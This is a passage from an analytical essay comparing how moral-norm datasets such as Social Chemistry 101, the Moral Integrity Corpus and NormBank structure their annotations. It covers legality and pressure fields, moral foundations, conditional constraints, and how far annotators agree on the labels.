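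The form's design probably explains part of this pattern. Its "Expected/OK" step covers both what nobody minds and what everybody demands. The form's examples put wearing clothes on this neutral step and wearing them in public under "strong pressure for", so pressure on "neutral" acts is built into the definitions. Transcription has a similar effect when agreement is low. For a rule such as "It's okay to steal from shops", the transcribed judgment would be neutral, agreement low and pressure against the action strong, even though most people don't regard shoplifting as neutral.

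Grading mistakes add to the effect. One worker graded the judgment in "Ghosting people is rude" (ghosting is cutting off contact without explanation) as 0, with agreement of 4 and pressure of −2. The form lists "rude" under "bad", so the judgment should have been −1 and the product −4. The mistake puts an ordinary case of disapproval among the neutral acts under strong pressure.

Individual records are clearer evidence for keeping law, pressure and judgment in separate fields. The two records in each pair below, also from the Hugging Face copy, differ in only one of the fields shown.

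| Actions compared | Judgment | Agreement | Pressure | Legality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting someone over words / not paying your utility bills | −2 / −2 | 4 / 4 | −2 / −2 | **Illegal / legal** |
| Throwing parties for others / fulfilling obligations to your family | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 | **0 / 2** | Legal / legal |
| Not paying your utility bills / telling people to "f*ck off" | **−2 / −1** | 4 / 4 | −2 / −2 | Legal / legal |

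A program would need the legality field to distinguish an assault from an unpaid bill, and the pressure field to distinguish a kindness that people are free to skip from one that their relatives expect. Any of these grades is open to dispute, since each comes from one worker, but a single scale of good and bad would lose these familiar distinctions.

### Is pressure a descriptive norm?

Forbes and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for including both legality and cultural pressure. They pair legality with prescriptive norms (what one ought to do) and cultural pressure with descriptive norms, which they explain as what one is socially influenced to do. The second pairing doesn't fit the usual theory.

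A descriptive dataset, in the sense used so far, records people's views without endorsing them. Social psychologists use "descriptive norm" more narrowly, to mean what most others do. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms from injunctive norms, which are what most others approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict, as in a park where most visitors disapprove of littering but most also litter. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a textbook chapter, treats "injunctive" and "prescriptive" as names for the same type of norm.

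By these definitions, pressure belongs with injunctive norms. Forsyth (1994), in *Norms*, counts hostility and pressure among the ways people condemn those who break a norm without an acceptable explanation. McDonald and Crandall (2015) describe how a group first tries to talk a deviant member into conforming and then, if the norm is important enough, lowers the person's status or excludes them. The form likewise defines its pressure values by what a culture encourages, discourages or frowns upon. Measuring a descriptive norm would require a different question, such as how many people run blenders before six in the morning. Neither Social Chemistry 101 nor the Moral Integrity Corpus includes such a question for its workers.

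Anticipated agreement is also closer to an injunctive norm. Someone who estimates that 80% of people consider littering bad is estimating what most others disapprove of, and Cialdini and colleagues define an injunctive norm in almost exactly those terms. The product of judgment and agreement is therefore a rough measure of an injunctive norm, despite its faults, and the pressure field records how strongly people feel that norm.

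Legality is a better match for prescriptive norms because laws tell people how to behave, but it covers only a small part of them. The form's example of a legal act is coughing without covering one's mouth, which most people would still say one ought not to do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, philosophers distinguish social norms, conventions and descriptive norms partly by the expectations that support them. The form covers expected approval but not expected behavior, so its fields cannot fully reproduce that distinction either.

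The pairing did not harm the annotations, because workers answered a question about pressure without having to apply the theory. But it could mislead someone who used the pressure field to infer how people behave. For example, a worker could truthfully report strong pressure against using a phone while driving in a town where most drivers do it.

### Severity instead of legality

The Moral Integrity Corpus has far fewer scales. Ziems and colleagues kept one agreement question and the moral foundations, dropped the other graded fields, and added violation severity.

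| What the field grades | Social Chemistry 101 | Moral Integrity Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of rule | Rule category | None |
| Moral concern | Five foundations | Six foundations, including liberty |
| How many people agree | Anticipated agreement, asked twice | Global consensus |
| How good or bad the action is | Social judgment | None; the judgment stays in the text |
| How serious a breach is | None | Violation severity |
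| Law | Legality | None |
| Social pressure | Cultural pressure | None |
| Control over the action | Agency | None |

For global consensus, workers estimate what percentage of people worldwide agree with the rule, using the same five ranges as before. The workers all lived in the United States, so they were guessing about most of the world. They also graded rules they had written themselves, which removes the need to transcribe a stranger's judgment but probably reduces the number of fringe views. Ziems and colleagues found so few answers in the three lowest ranges that they merged those ranges into one when they trained models to predict global consensus.

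For violation severity, workers grade how serious it is to break the rule: 1 is fine, 2 unwise, 3 bad, 4 horrible and 5 worst. Ziems and colleagues give five example annotations.

| Rule | Consensus | Severity | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to kill your significant other | Over 99% | 5 | Harm, betrayal |
| It is unhelpful to make up facts | Over 99% | 1 | Betrayal |
| Strangers do not have the authority to discipline other strangers' children | About 50% | 3 | Subversion |
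| It is good to be involved in a community of faith | About 50% | 1 | Loyalty, sanctity |
| People should have the right to voluntarily end their own life | 5–25% | 3 | Liberty |

Severity and consensus measure different things. Nearly everyone accepts the rules against murder and against making up facts, but the two rules are at opposite ends of the severity scale. The worker who wrote the rule about ending one's own life expected at most a quarter of the world to agree with it but still considered breaking it bad. Ziems and colleagues also used severity to check their source material. They called an exchange "interesting" if the chatbot's reply agreed or disagreed with at least one rule whose severity was 3 or more. They report that over 90% of the data is both reasonable and interesting.

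Severity overlaps with social judgment when a rule forbids something, since breaking the rule against murder and committing murder are the same act. When a rule recommends something, the upper half of the social judgment scale measures how generous it is to act, while severity measures how serious it is not to. Driving a friend to the airport is good, but few people would mind much if you didn't. Reporting child abuse is only "expected/OK" in the Social Chemistry 101 record, the same grade reading before bed would get, yet hardly anyone would call a failure to report it "fine". A severity field would separate reporting child abuse from reading before bed.

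The missing legality field matters most for conversations about crime. In the marijuana example, the law appears only in free text, in the word "illegally" in the question and in one of the four rules, "Breaking the law is wrong". A company that wanted to find every chatbot reply that condones a crime would have to search the free text. The nearest structured label is the authority foundation, which Ziems and colleagues assign to the rule about breaking the law, but authority also covers respecting teachers and setting boundaries at home.

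### Five foundations or six

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. *Social Chemistry 101* uses the original five. Each label names a concern and its opposite, as in care/harm, because the social judgment field already records whether the action is good or bad.

| Foundation | Example in Social Chemistry 101 | Positive motive in the Moral Integrity Corpus |
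|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | It's mean to tell someone they aren't as attractive as someone else | Wanting others to be safe, healthy and happy |
| Fairness/cheating | It's wrong to copy someone's answers in an exam | Wanting people to get equal or equitable treatment |
| Loyalty/betrayal | It's rude for a cheerleader to boo their own team | Wanting unity, and wanting people to keep promises to their group |
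| Authority/subversion | It's rude to walk away while your boss is talking to you | Wanting to respect roles, duties, privacy, peace and order |
| Sanctity/degradation | It's disgusting to pee into a public pool | Wanting people and things to be clean, pure, innocent and holy |
| Liberty/oppression | Not included | Wanting people to be free to make their own decisions |

Ziems and colleagues defined the foundations as motives so that workers could apply them to the viewpoint in a chatbot's reply. In their five worked annotations, the worker names the negative side, such as "harm" or "subversion", whenever the reply disagrees with the rule, and the positive side whenever it agrees. In these examples, the choice of side adds no information beyond the reply alignment field.

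Social Chemistry 101 leaves out liberty, which affects how workers classify rules. One worker labeled "It's wrong to tell your partner what to do" as authority/subversion. The Moral Integrity Corpus gives a very similar rule, about controlling what a partner does with their body, as an example of liberty. A count of authority labels in Social Chemistry 101 would therefore include some objections to bossiness along with calls for obedience.

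Some rules are hard to assign to one of the six foundations. Ziems and colleagues connect "It is bad to use harmful substances" with harm, but their instructions list "You shouldn't do drugs" under sanctity. They considered several other foundations that psychologists have proposed, including honesty and ownership, but left them out partly because they did not find them in an early look at the conversations. Yet their qualifying test includes "Lying is wrong", with loyalty/betrayal as the correct answer, and their instructions use "It is bad to steal" as an example of fairness. Workers therefore learned to put lying under loyalty and theft under fairness before they started, so the labels partly reflect that training.

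The theory has also changed since both teams designed their forms. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) uses a revised version that splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match effort or merit). A rule against discriminating against disabled people would fall under equality and a rule against copying exam answers probably under proportionality, whereas Social Chemistry 101 puts both under fairness/cheating. The corpus also has a "thin morality" label for moral judgments that do not clearly involve any foundation. Social Chemistry 101 can represent something similar by combining two fields. For "It's wrong not to give your sibling's partner your blessing", the worker chose the category morality/ethics and no foundation.

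Later datasets have mostly kept the older versions. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026). They traced the great majority to three sources, including Social Chemistry 101, and found almost no use of the updated moral foundations questionnaires. They also summarized objections to moral foundations theory. Critics consider the choice of foundations arbitrary and too focused on Europe and the United States, and some argue that the theory mistakes personality traits, such as authoritarianism, for morality.

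### The test on news headlines

Forbes and colleagues used the foundation labels mainly to study political news. They trained GPT-2 XL, a language model that is now long obsolete, on their own dataset and had it generate a rule of thumb and its attributes for each of 50,000 headlines from 2018. They then compared the labels with five-point ratings of each news source's political leaning and factual reliability.

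| Label on the generated rule | Correlation with a right-leaning source | Correlation with a reliable source, controlling for leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness/cheating | −0.050 | Not significant |
| Care/harm | −0.033 | −0.016 |
| Loyalty/betrayal | 0.026 | −0.007 |
| Sanctity/degradation | 0.014 | −0.017 |
| Authority/subversion | Not significant | Not significant |
| Category: morality/ethics | −0.069 | −0.022 |
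| Category: advice | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Headlines from left-leaning sources produced slightly more rules about fairness and care, while those from right-leaning sources produced slightly more about loyalty and sanctity. Reliable sources produced more advice and fewer moral rules. Forbes and colleagues consider the political results strong support for earlier psychological research, which found that liberals put most weight on care and fairness while conservatives valued the five foundations more evenly. Ziems and colleagues found that pattern more directly when they gave their own workers a short moral foundations questionnaire.

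"Strong" overstates the correlations found in the headlines. With 50,000 headlines, even a tiny correlation can be statistically significant. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, and for fairness and political leaning this is 0.050², or a quarter of one percent. The largest correlation in the table, for the morality category, corresponds to less than half of one percent. The earlier research would also predict a difference on authority, but the headlines show none.

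The labels also come from a model's own rules, so the results combine any slant in the headlines with whatever the model learned in training. Even a perfect model would have trouble separating a newspaper's moral outlook from its choice of stories. A headline about wage discrimination will tend to produce a rule about fairness whichever newspaper prints it, and left-leaning newspapers may print more such headlines.

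## How NormBank attaches conditions to a behaviour

Most of a NormBank record describes the circumstances in which a norm applies, which Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus have no field for. Each record consists of a setting, a behaviour, a list of conditions and one of three norm labels: expected, okay or unexpected. NormBank has no scales for legality, pressure or severity.

### Starting with the behaviour

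A NormBank worker receives a setting and a behaviour, such as a dentist's office and "ask for a toothbrush", and has to think of and describe circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, then ones in which it would be merely okay, and finally ones in which it would be unexpected. Social Chemistry 101 workers instead read about something that happened and write a rule about it.

Ziems and colleagues show a completed form for the toothbrush, with two sets of circumstances under "expected". In the first, a child is about to leave and a dental hygienist is present. In the second, the person asking is brushing someone's teeth and a dental assistant is present. The child presumably wants a free toothbrush, while the other person needs one for work. A worker who began with a story about a child's check-up would probably not have thought of the second case.

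The form also has boxes for behaviours that are always or never expected in a setting, with instructions to look for creative conditions before ticking them. Ziems and colleagues also paid workers a bonus of $0.18 for each added constraint, which encouraged detail and probably some padding. One record in the Hugging Face copy of NormBank has ten constraints, which would have earned up to $1.80 at the advertised rate. In that record, it is normal to go for a walk on a country road if the walker is not naked and does not have Alzheimer's disease, appendicitis, blood poisoning, a broken leg, diarrhoea, Ebola, heart failure, malaria or pneumonia.

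Filling in this form takes more skill than choosing a point on a scale, so workers received more training. They had to live in the United States and have a good record on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They also had to answer five of six test questions correctly on the first attempt. In a trial round, Ziems and colleagues wrote between 75 and 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 submissions, and workers needed three good submissions to move on. Median pay was $30 an hour.

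The test taught workers where the labels begin and end. Carrying a gun on an airplane can be "expected" (an air marshal is the obvious case), but reading a book is not "expected" of a passenger, who is free to look out of the window. A behaviour also cannot be both "expected" and "okay" under the same constraints. In standard deontic logic, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so "okay" is narrower than the operator P. It is closer to "optional", which means that both doing the act and leaving it undone are permitted:

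P(p) ∧ P(¬p)

Olson and colleagues' norm frames use the same three-way division.

### The parts of a scene

Workers choose most conditions from menus that follow a taxonomy called SCENE, short for Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette. Ziems and colleagues took the taxonomy's structure from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 described social life as theatre. In his account, people play roles in front of an audience, and the setting and the role largely determine which behaviour is in character. *SCENE* (2026), a benchmark about hidden norms in group chats, is unrelated.

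| Part | What it describes | Main source | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | The place, such as a bank or classroom | A database of everyday concepts; scene labels from films | 129 settings |
| Environment | The surroundings, such as country, noise or time of day | Research on how norms form | 404 constraints |
| Roles | The part someone plays, such as customer or server | GPT-3 | 928 roles |
| Attributes | A person's properties, such as age or diet | Research literature; lists of adjectives | 578 constraints |
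| Behaviours | The act in question, and whatever else people are doing | GPT-3 | About 113 per setting |

The settings come from ConceptNet, which supplied 80, and MovieGraphs, which supplied 255. Ziems and colleagues do not explain how these 335 became 129, though the two sources probably overlap.

The environment menu is the broadest, covering 195 countries as well as crowding, cleanliness, lighting, weather, holidays and historical periods. For the blender at 5am, a worker would probably use "time of day" and perhaps "noise". One group of conditions came from the annotators, who wanted to record whether a place was formal or informal, sacred or secular, or open only to adults, only to men or only to women.

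Ziems and colleagues generated roles by having GPT-3 complete phrases such as "Some roles at a casino:", which produced an average of 5.5 roles per setting. That makes about 710 roles for 129 settings, so some of the 928 roles must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from settings that the team later dropped.

NormBank uses "attributes" in a narrower sense to mean a person's properties, which include religion, education, marital status, social class and medical condition. One open-ended group contains adjectives for temporary states, such as "dizzy", and another contains adjectives for lasting characteristics, such as "blonde".

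The prompts for behaviours had to be more elaborate, because a language model asked what people do in a restaurant will mostly list eating and ordering. Some prompts asked what someone would *never* do in a setting, and some added "if you were" followed by an attribute. GPT-3 wrote an average of 776.5 behaviours per setting. Programs and a manual check then cut that average to 112.6.

The filters helped separate a norm into parts. Ziems and colleagues describe removing words of negation such as "never" and "forget to", so that "never smoke" became "smoke" and the verdict could be recorded in the label. "Should" and "properly" were removed for similar reasons. The filters also rejected any behaviour that contained a dependent clause. "Making loud noises while others are sleeping", which Social Chemistry 101 treats as a single action, would fail this filter. "Making loud noises" would pass,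 and an annotator would then have to add the condition that others are sleeping.

Shorter conditions could still get through. In one record, the setting is a bedroom and the behaviour is "drink alcohol in public", which includes a condition, "in public", that conflicts with the setting.

### How to build a condition

A constraint has four parts: a category, a name, a relation and a value. The first four rows below come from the toothbrush form.

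| Category | Name | Relation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's attribute | Age bracket | is | child |
| Some other person's role | Dentist's office role | is | dental hygienist |
| What the person is also doing | Dentist's office behaviour | is | about to leave |
| The person's role | Dentist's office role | is | patient |
| Environment | Temperature | is | freezing |

The category helps the worker find the right menu, and the other three parts state the condition. Workers negate a condition by choosing "is not" instead of "is" as the relation. They can also type their own entries in any field.

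The form calls the person who performs the behaviour PERSON and anyone else OTHER. The condition "OTHER's role is roommate" therefore records a type of person, which Social Chemistry 101's person field does not.

Constraints in the same table on the form are joined by AND. To add an alternative, the worker presses a button that opens a new table, and the form joins the tables by OR. The blender norm might look like this:

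Setting: apartment. Behaviour: run a blender. Label: unexpected.

(time of day is "early morning" ∧ OTHER's behaviour is "sleeping") ∨ (OTHER's behaviour is "talking on the phone")

Logicians call an OR of ANDs disjunctive normal form (DNF). Each bracket describes a case that by itself makes the blender unexpected. A program can match "OTHER's behaviour is sleeping" against its data on the flat, and a worker can reuse the constraint in other norms.

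In the Hugging Face copy, each row contains one list of constraints joined by AND, so alternatives are in separate rows. The copy also renames the labels "taboo", "normal" and "expected". Splitting the alternatives does little harm to the verdicts, since each list was supposed to be sufficient on its own. But the rows do not identify the worker, so a user cannot tell which lists the same worker offered together as a full account of a behaviour.

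Like NormBank rows, Olson and colleagues' frames describe a context using only conditions joined by AND. The frames also store each norm under the agent who holds it. A NormBank row doesn't record whose norm it is, even though workers may disagree about what is expected.

### Eating shrimp

Two of the six test questions check whether workers can translate ordinary English into this format. These questions ask when "eating shrimp" in a restaurant is unexpected and when it is okay. Workers are to assume that Judaism, Hinduism, and vegan and vegetarian diets rule out shellfish.

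The proposed conditions for "unexpected" are:

religion is Judaism ∧ religion is Hinduism ∧ diet is vegan ∧ diet is vegetarian

In English, "Jews and Hindus and vegans and vegetarians don't eat shrimp" describes four groups of people. The worker's answer is wrong because it joins these groups by AND in one table, which requires one diner to belong to all four. The worker should have made four tables with one constraint each, which the form would join by OR.

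| Diner | All four conditions, joined by AND | Four conditions, joined by OR |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish, eats meat | Does not apply | Unexpected |
| Vegan, no religion | Does not apply | Unexpected |
| No religion, eats everything | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Shrimp would be a surprising order for somebody who met all four conditions, so the AND version is not exactly false, but it applies to almost nobody.

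The next question proposes conditions for "okay":

religion is not Judaism ∧ religion is not Hinduism ∧ diet is not vegan ∧ diet is not vegetarian

Here AND is correct. Shrimp is okay for a diner who belongs to none of the four groups, and belonging to none of them means failing to belong to each one. Logicians know this as one of De Morgan's laws:

¬(A ∨ B ∨ C ∨ D) = ¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D

If a worker forgets a group, the "okay" list gives the wrong answer for that group, whereas the "unexpected" tables are still right about everyone they describe even if a worker leaves out vegans. Even the official answer has this problem, because a diner with a shellfish allergy meets all four conditions. A conscientious attempt to avoid it can produce an entry like the walker with nine excluded illnesses. In English, the "usually" in "it's usually okay" allows for the forgotten cases.

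The premise about Hinduism is also doubtful, because many Hindus in coastal regions of India eat shrimp. A worker could add a country or a diet to the condition, but workers learn from the test that the religion alone is enough.

### The same coffee in different hands

In the café example, drinking coffee is acceptable for a customer but out of place for a barista on duty, although the setting and behaviour are the same. In Ziems and colleagues' third case, a child drinking coffee in a classroom is also out of place.

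Comparing the barista with the customer shows that the verdict depends on the person's role. The pupil is a less clear comparison, differing from the customer in setting, role and age at once. Finding out which of these matters would take further records, such as one for an adult student with a coffee in a lecture, which most people would accept.

Researchers call groups of examples like these contrast sets. They help prevent language models from learning shortcuts, a common problem in training. If every record about coffee were labelled "okay", a model could get them all right by noticing the word "coffee" and ignoring the rest, but it would then get the barista case wrong. When the same behaviour appears under more than one label, the model has to use the conditions to predict the answer.

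Ziems and colleagues also wanted cases that people don't normally mention. They found that Delphi, a model of the time that judged short descriptions of conduct, gave negative judgements of yelling, of clenching one's fists and breathing heavily, and of asking personal questions about someone's sex life. In NormBank, these are acceptable on a roller coaster, on a running track and in a doctor's surgery, respectively. Delphi's answers are reasonable for the most typical case, but a model that always answers for that case will be wrong about the doctor's questions. Conditions can also interact, as with the waiter who may not drink soda at work, so a person has to judge the combination as well as its parts.

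The format may itself create a shortcut, since a model could treat "is not" as a hint that the answer is "okay". Following the shrimp pattern, workers tend to describe what is okay by listing exclusions. In a small sample of 71 records displayed in the Hugging Face copy, 11 of the 25 labelled "normal" contain a negated constraint, compared with 7 of the 37 labelled "taboo".

### Counting the norms

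NormBank's 155,423 norms use constraints 408,407 times, an average of 2.63 per norm. Most of these uses involve roles and attributes, and the most common attributes are age and the two groups of adjectives. The remaining uses are split fairly evenly between behaviours and the environment.

Anyone who looks these figures up in the paper's summary table will find them under the wrong headings.

| Figure | Heading in the table | Description in the caption |
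|---|---|---|
| 408,407 | Norms | Annotated constraints |
| 155,423 | Situations | Annotated norms |
| 70,215 | Constraints | Unique situations |

Dividing 408,407 by 155,423 gives 2.63, the average reported in the table, which supports the caption's description of the first two figures. The third figure is less clear. The training, development and test portions in that column add up to 74,664, more than the stated total, which makes sense if the column counts distinct items and some appear in more than one portion. These items could be situations, as the caption says, in NormBank's sense of conditions that hold together. They could also be constraints, but the paper's abstract gives 63,000 for those.

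The reported number of norms also varies. In a footnote about identity, Ziems and colleagues report that 40,000 of 169,000 norms (24%) mention things like gender, religion or country. If the total were 155,423, the share would be about 26%. The larger total may come from an earlier version of the data.

### Conditions written as sentences

Other researchers let people write the conditions in plain English. Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, took about 10,000 norms from Social Chemistry 101 and showed each to five workers. Each worker completed the norm once with "especially if..." and once with "unless...". The first addition is a strengthener, which gives people more reason to accept the norm, and the second is a weakener, which gives them less.

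For the norm "You should help your family with funeral expenses", one strengthener is "They have asked you to chip in" and one weakener is "You are not financially stable to help out". Workers could not restate or negate the norm, but they could mark it as impossible to update. They wrote nearly 96,000 strengtheners and weakeners. In a separate check, other workers correctly identified 90% of the strengtheners and 85% of the weakeners.

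These sentences record a change in strength without requiring a new verdict. Being short of money weakens the duty to pay for a funeral, but it doesn't make paying wrong or even surprising. In NormBank, a worker would have to decide whether the poor relative's contribution was still "expected" or had become "okay". But NormBank has a verdict for each list of conditions. If the family has asked for money and the relative is broke, Rudinger and colleagues' data contains one sentence that strengthens the duty and one that weakens it, with no way to combine them.

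The wording of a plain sentence also sometimes seems to reveal whether it strengthens or weakens a norm. Rudinger and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to tell strengtheners from weakeners. When it saw only the addition, without the norm, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common answer.

In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) collected the questions that lead to such conditions. Workers imagined that a colleague had asked for advice about a situation and wrote down what they would want to know before giving it. For "tipping people decently", their questions included "Can you afford to tip?" and "Was the service good?" Five workers wrote a question for each of 6,425 situations, and two or more of them asked exactly the same question in only 10% of situations.

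Pyatkin and colleagues used GPT-3 to write questions for the additions that Rudinger and colleagues had collected. For the norm "Your kids should be your number one priority", the question "What are your kids' ages?" fits both a strengthener (they are toddlers) and a weakener (they are adults). The question resembles the name of a field, and its answers resemble the values. In SCENE, the field would be OTHER's age bracket. But among questions that fitted both kinds of answer, the most common first word was "why", and SCENE has no category for motives. Annotators can type a motive into another field, but the menus won't prompt them to.

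Pyatkin and colleagues also devised a measure of how much a question matters. One model invents a weakening answer and a strengthening answer, and Delphi estimates how likely each resulting situation is to be bad, okay or good. The question's score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

score = JSD(P_weaker ‖ P_stronger)

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If somebody offers a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" scores well because the answer could be a colleague or a toddler, while "When did you offer it?" scores poorly. The same calculation could help a schema's designer decide which fields to include, although Delphi's mistakes would carry over.

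*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest collection, with 578,000 contexts for 115,000 actions from Social Chemistry 101 and an explanation for each context. Setting a fire is more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "to get revenge" or in a field of dry grass, where the fire is likely to burn out of control. That last reason helps a reader extend the norm to a hayloft, which the context doesn't mention. One NormBank record labels it taboo for a man to wear earrings in church, but no field gives the reason, so a reader can't sensibly extend the norm or challenge the thinking behind it.

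Models generated all of this text. GPT-3 generated the first examples, and a smaller model then trained repeatedly on filtered versions of its own output. Human reviewers judged 86% of the contexts in a sample valid. The invalid ones included "staying up all night while in a relationship", where being in a relationship makes no difference.

Rao and colleagues criticise NormBank for forcing contexts into fixed categories, which they think narrows and fragments them. Their data only partly supports this criticism. When they sorted 200 contexts by hand, the frequent types included the role of the person acting, the roles of others, timing and location, all of which SCENE can record. SCENE most clearly loses information about relationships and shared history. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, a bad breakup and the ex's new relationship make it more acceptable not to want to stay friends.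 A worker could record "OTHER's role is ex", but would have to type in the breakup and the new partner as text.

| Collection | Form of the condition | Effect recorded | Reason given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormBank | Constraints joined by AND and OR | Expected, okay or unexpected | No |
| Rudinger and colleagues | A sentence | Norm becomes stronger or weaker | No |
| Pyatkin and colleagues | A question that workers wrote | None until someone answers it | No |
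| Rao and colleagues | A phrase or sentence | Action becomes more or less acceptable | Yes |

The word "strengthen" has different meanings in the second and fourth rows. Rudinger and colleagues use it to mean strengthening the norm, while Rao and colleagues use it to mean strengthening the case for the action. For "It's nice to let your mom borrow your car", anything that strengthens one also strengthens the other. But for "It's rude to flake out on someone", anything that makes flaking out more acceptable weakens the norm. Anyone merging the two collections would have to reverse one set of labels for every norm that condemns an action.

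Fields make it easier for a program to find every norm for baristas, replace "is" with "is not", or count how many norms mention religion, as Ziems and colleagues did to look for prejudice.

NormBank loses this advantage wherever workers typed long values of their own. In one record, watching the sunset in a park is taboo for a visitor when the "condition or state" is "park closes at 2 pm for public due to construction". A program can match that value only if another record repeats it exactly. To connect the closure to the taboo, it would also need the information that the sun sets after 2 pm.

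Recent designs use different formats. Olson and colleagues use conditions that a program can match, while Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, cite NormBank but leave both norms and conditions in ordinary sentences. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write scenarios for 610 cultural norms, some with versions in which a person has yet to act, follows the norm or breaks it. Only the behaviour changes between these versions, whereas NormBank keeps the behaviour fixed and varies the conditions. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to check that the rewriting had preserved the conditions. If the conditions were in fields, a program could do this by comparing values.

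## How far annotators agree on the labels

A grade such as "bad" or "severity 3" is useful only if it depends more on the rule than on which worker graded it. The founding projects offer different evidence about this. The Moral Integrity Corpus has standard agreement statistics, Social Chemistry 101 has a study of how answers vary with a worker's background, and NormBank has outside ratings of finished records.

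### Two measures of agreement

In the Moral Integrity Corpus, workers labeled the rules they had written themselves. To find out whether other people would choose the same labels, Ziems and colleagues collected three sets of labels for each rule from new annotators. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and an intraclass correlation.

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree if someone shuffled their labels at random:

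α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Klaus Krippendorff advised researchers to look for at least 0.8, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

Alpha can be low even when people usually give the same answer. Suppose two workers check 100 rules for the sanctity foundation. Each marks ten rules, including four that both mark, so they disagree on only 12. But because both leave most rules unmarked, shuffling their labels would produce only about 18 disagreements. Alpha is therefore 1 − 12/18, or about 0.33.

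An intraclass correlation divides the variation in scores into real differences between rules and noise, which includes workers' different standards as well as their slips. The reliability of an average of k ratings is:

ICC(1,k) = V_rules / (V_rules + V_noise / k)

Averaging workers' ratings preserves the differences between rules but reduces the noise, because one worker's harshness partly cancels out another's leniency. If the noise variance were three times the variance between rules, a single rating would have a reliability of 0.25, an average of three ratings 0.5, and an average of fifty about 0.94.

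| Label | Krippendorff's alpha | Intraclass correlation of an average |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Care | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Liberty | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Fairness | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Authority | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Reply alignment | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Sanctity | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Violation severity | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Global consensus | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Ziems and colleagues describe the agreement in the right-hand column as fair to moderate. Alpha is more relevant to anyone who uses one worker's label, as most users of the corpus will, and no alpha in the table reaches 0.5.

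The reliability of a single label can't be calculated from the right-hand column because the number of raters is unclear. Ziems and colleagues give k as 186, but each rule had three sets of labels. The team that wrote the rules also had 186 members, so k may be the size of a pool of workers rather than the number of ratings in each average.

Global consensus has the lowest alpha, so workers agreed least about how many people agree. Ziems and colleagues expected low values for consensus and severity because people may use a five-point scale differently, so that one worker's 3 is another's 4. That is plausible, especially for severity, which has the second-lowest alpha but the second-highest intraclass correlation. Some versions of alpha count a 3 against a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 against a 5, which would lower alpha considerably when workers differ by only one point, but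 Ziems and colleagues don't specify which version they used. Alpha for consensus is probably also low because workers were reluctant to choose the three lowest ranges. When most answers fall in the same two ranges, chance agreement is high, which lowers alpha, as in the sanctity example.

### When a classifier beats the annotators

Ziems and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and ALBERT, to predict the labels, and concluded that the models matched or exceeded human performance. Both models are now obsolete, but the comparison still matters for judging the labels. The table below reports F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a classifier misses labels or adds wrong ones.

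| Label | Measure | ALBERT | "Human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation severity | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Global consensus | Correlation | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Reply alignment | F1 | 76.0 | 82.9 |
| Care | F1 | 75.3 | 57.3 |
| Fairness | F1 | 59.6 | 35.1 |
| Liberty | F1 | 58.0 | 32.1 |
| Loyalty | F1 | 62.7 | 48.2 |
| Authority | F1 | 54.3 | 37.8 |
| Sanctity | F1 | 40.8 | 30.8 |

The claim is false for reply alignment, on which people did better. For the other labels, its meaning depends on what the "human" scores measure, which the paper never explains. They most likely measure how closely a new annotator's labels match those of the worker who wrote the rule. If so, the human score for severity reflects agreement between two people's opinions, not how well people understand severity.

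A classifier has an advantage in such a comparison because it learns from tens of thousands of labels by many workers. Its prediction therefore tends towards the answer a typical worker would give. That answer is usually closer to any one worker's grade than a second worker's grade is, because the second worker's grade contains personal noise too.

To estimate the size of this advantage, suppose two individuals' grades correlate at R, and their errors are independent and equally large. A perfect prediction of the typical grade would then correlate with one person's grade at √R, which is about 0.55 for severity (√0.30) and 0.41 for consensus (√0.17). BERT scored 0.53 and 0.41, and ALBERT scored 0.59 and 0.44. Noise in individual labels could therefore account for nearly the whole gap between the human and model scores, if the human scores are, as they seem to be, correlations between two individuals'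 grades.

ALBERT's scores are slightly above these limits, perhaps partly because of how Ziems and colleagues split the data. They kept conversations from appearing in both the training and test sets, but they don't mention doing the same for workers. If a worker appears in both, a classifier could learn that a certain turn of phrase comes from someone who grades harshly.

The paper also gives squared errors for the consensus predictions: 1.18 for people and 45.2 for ALBERT. The two figures can't be in the same units, because the largest possible squared error on a five-point scale is (5 − 1)², or 16.

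### Fifty workers for each rule

*Social Chemistry 101* reports no alpha or similar agreement coefficient. Most of its rules have only one breakdown, so agreement on them can't be measured. For 400 rules, however, Forbes and colleagues collected breakdowns from 50 workers per rule to see how answers varied with workers' backgrounds.

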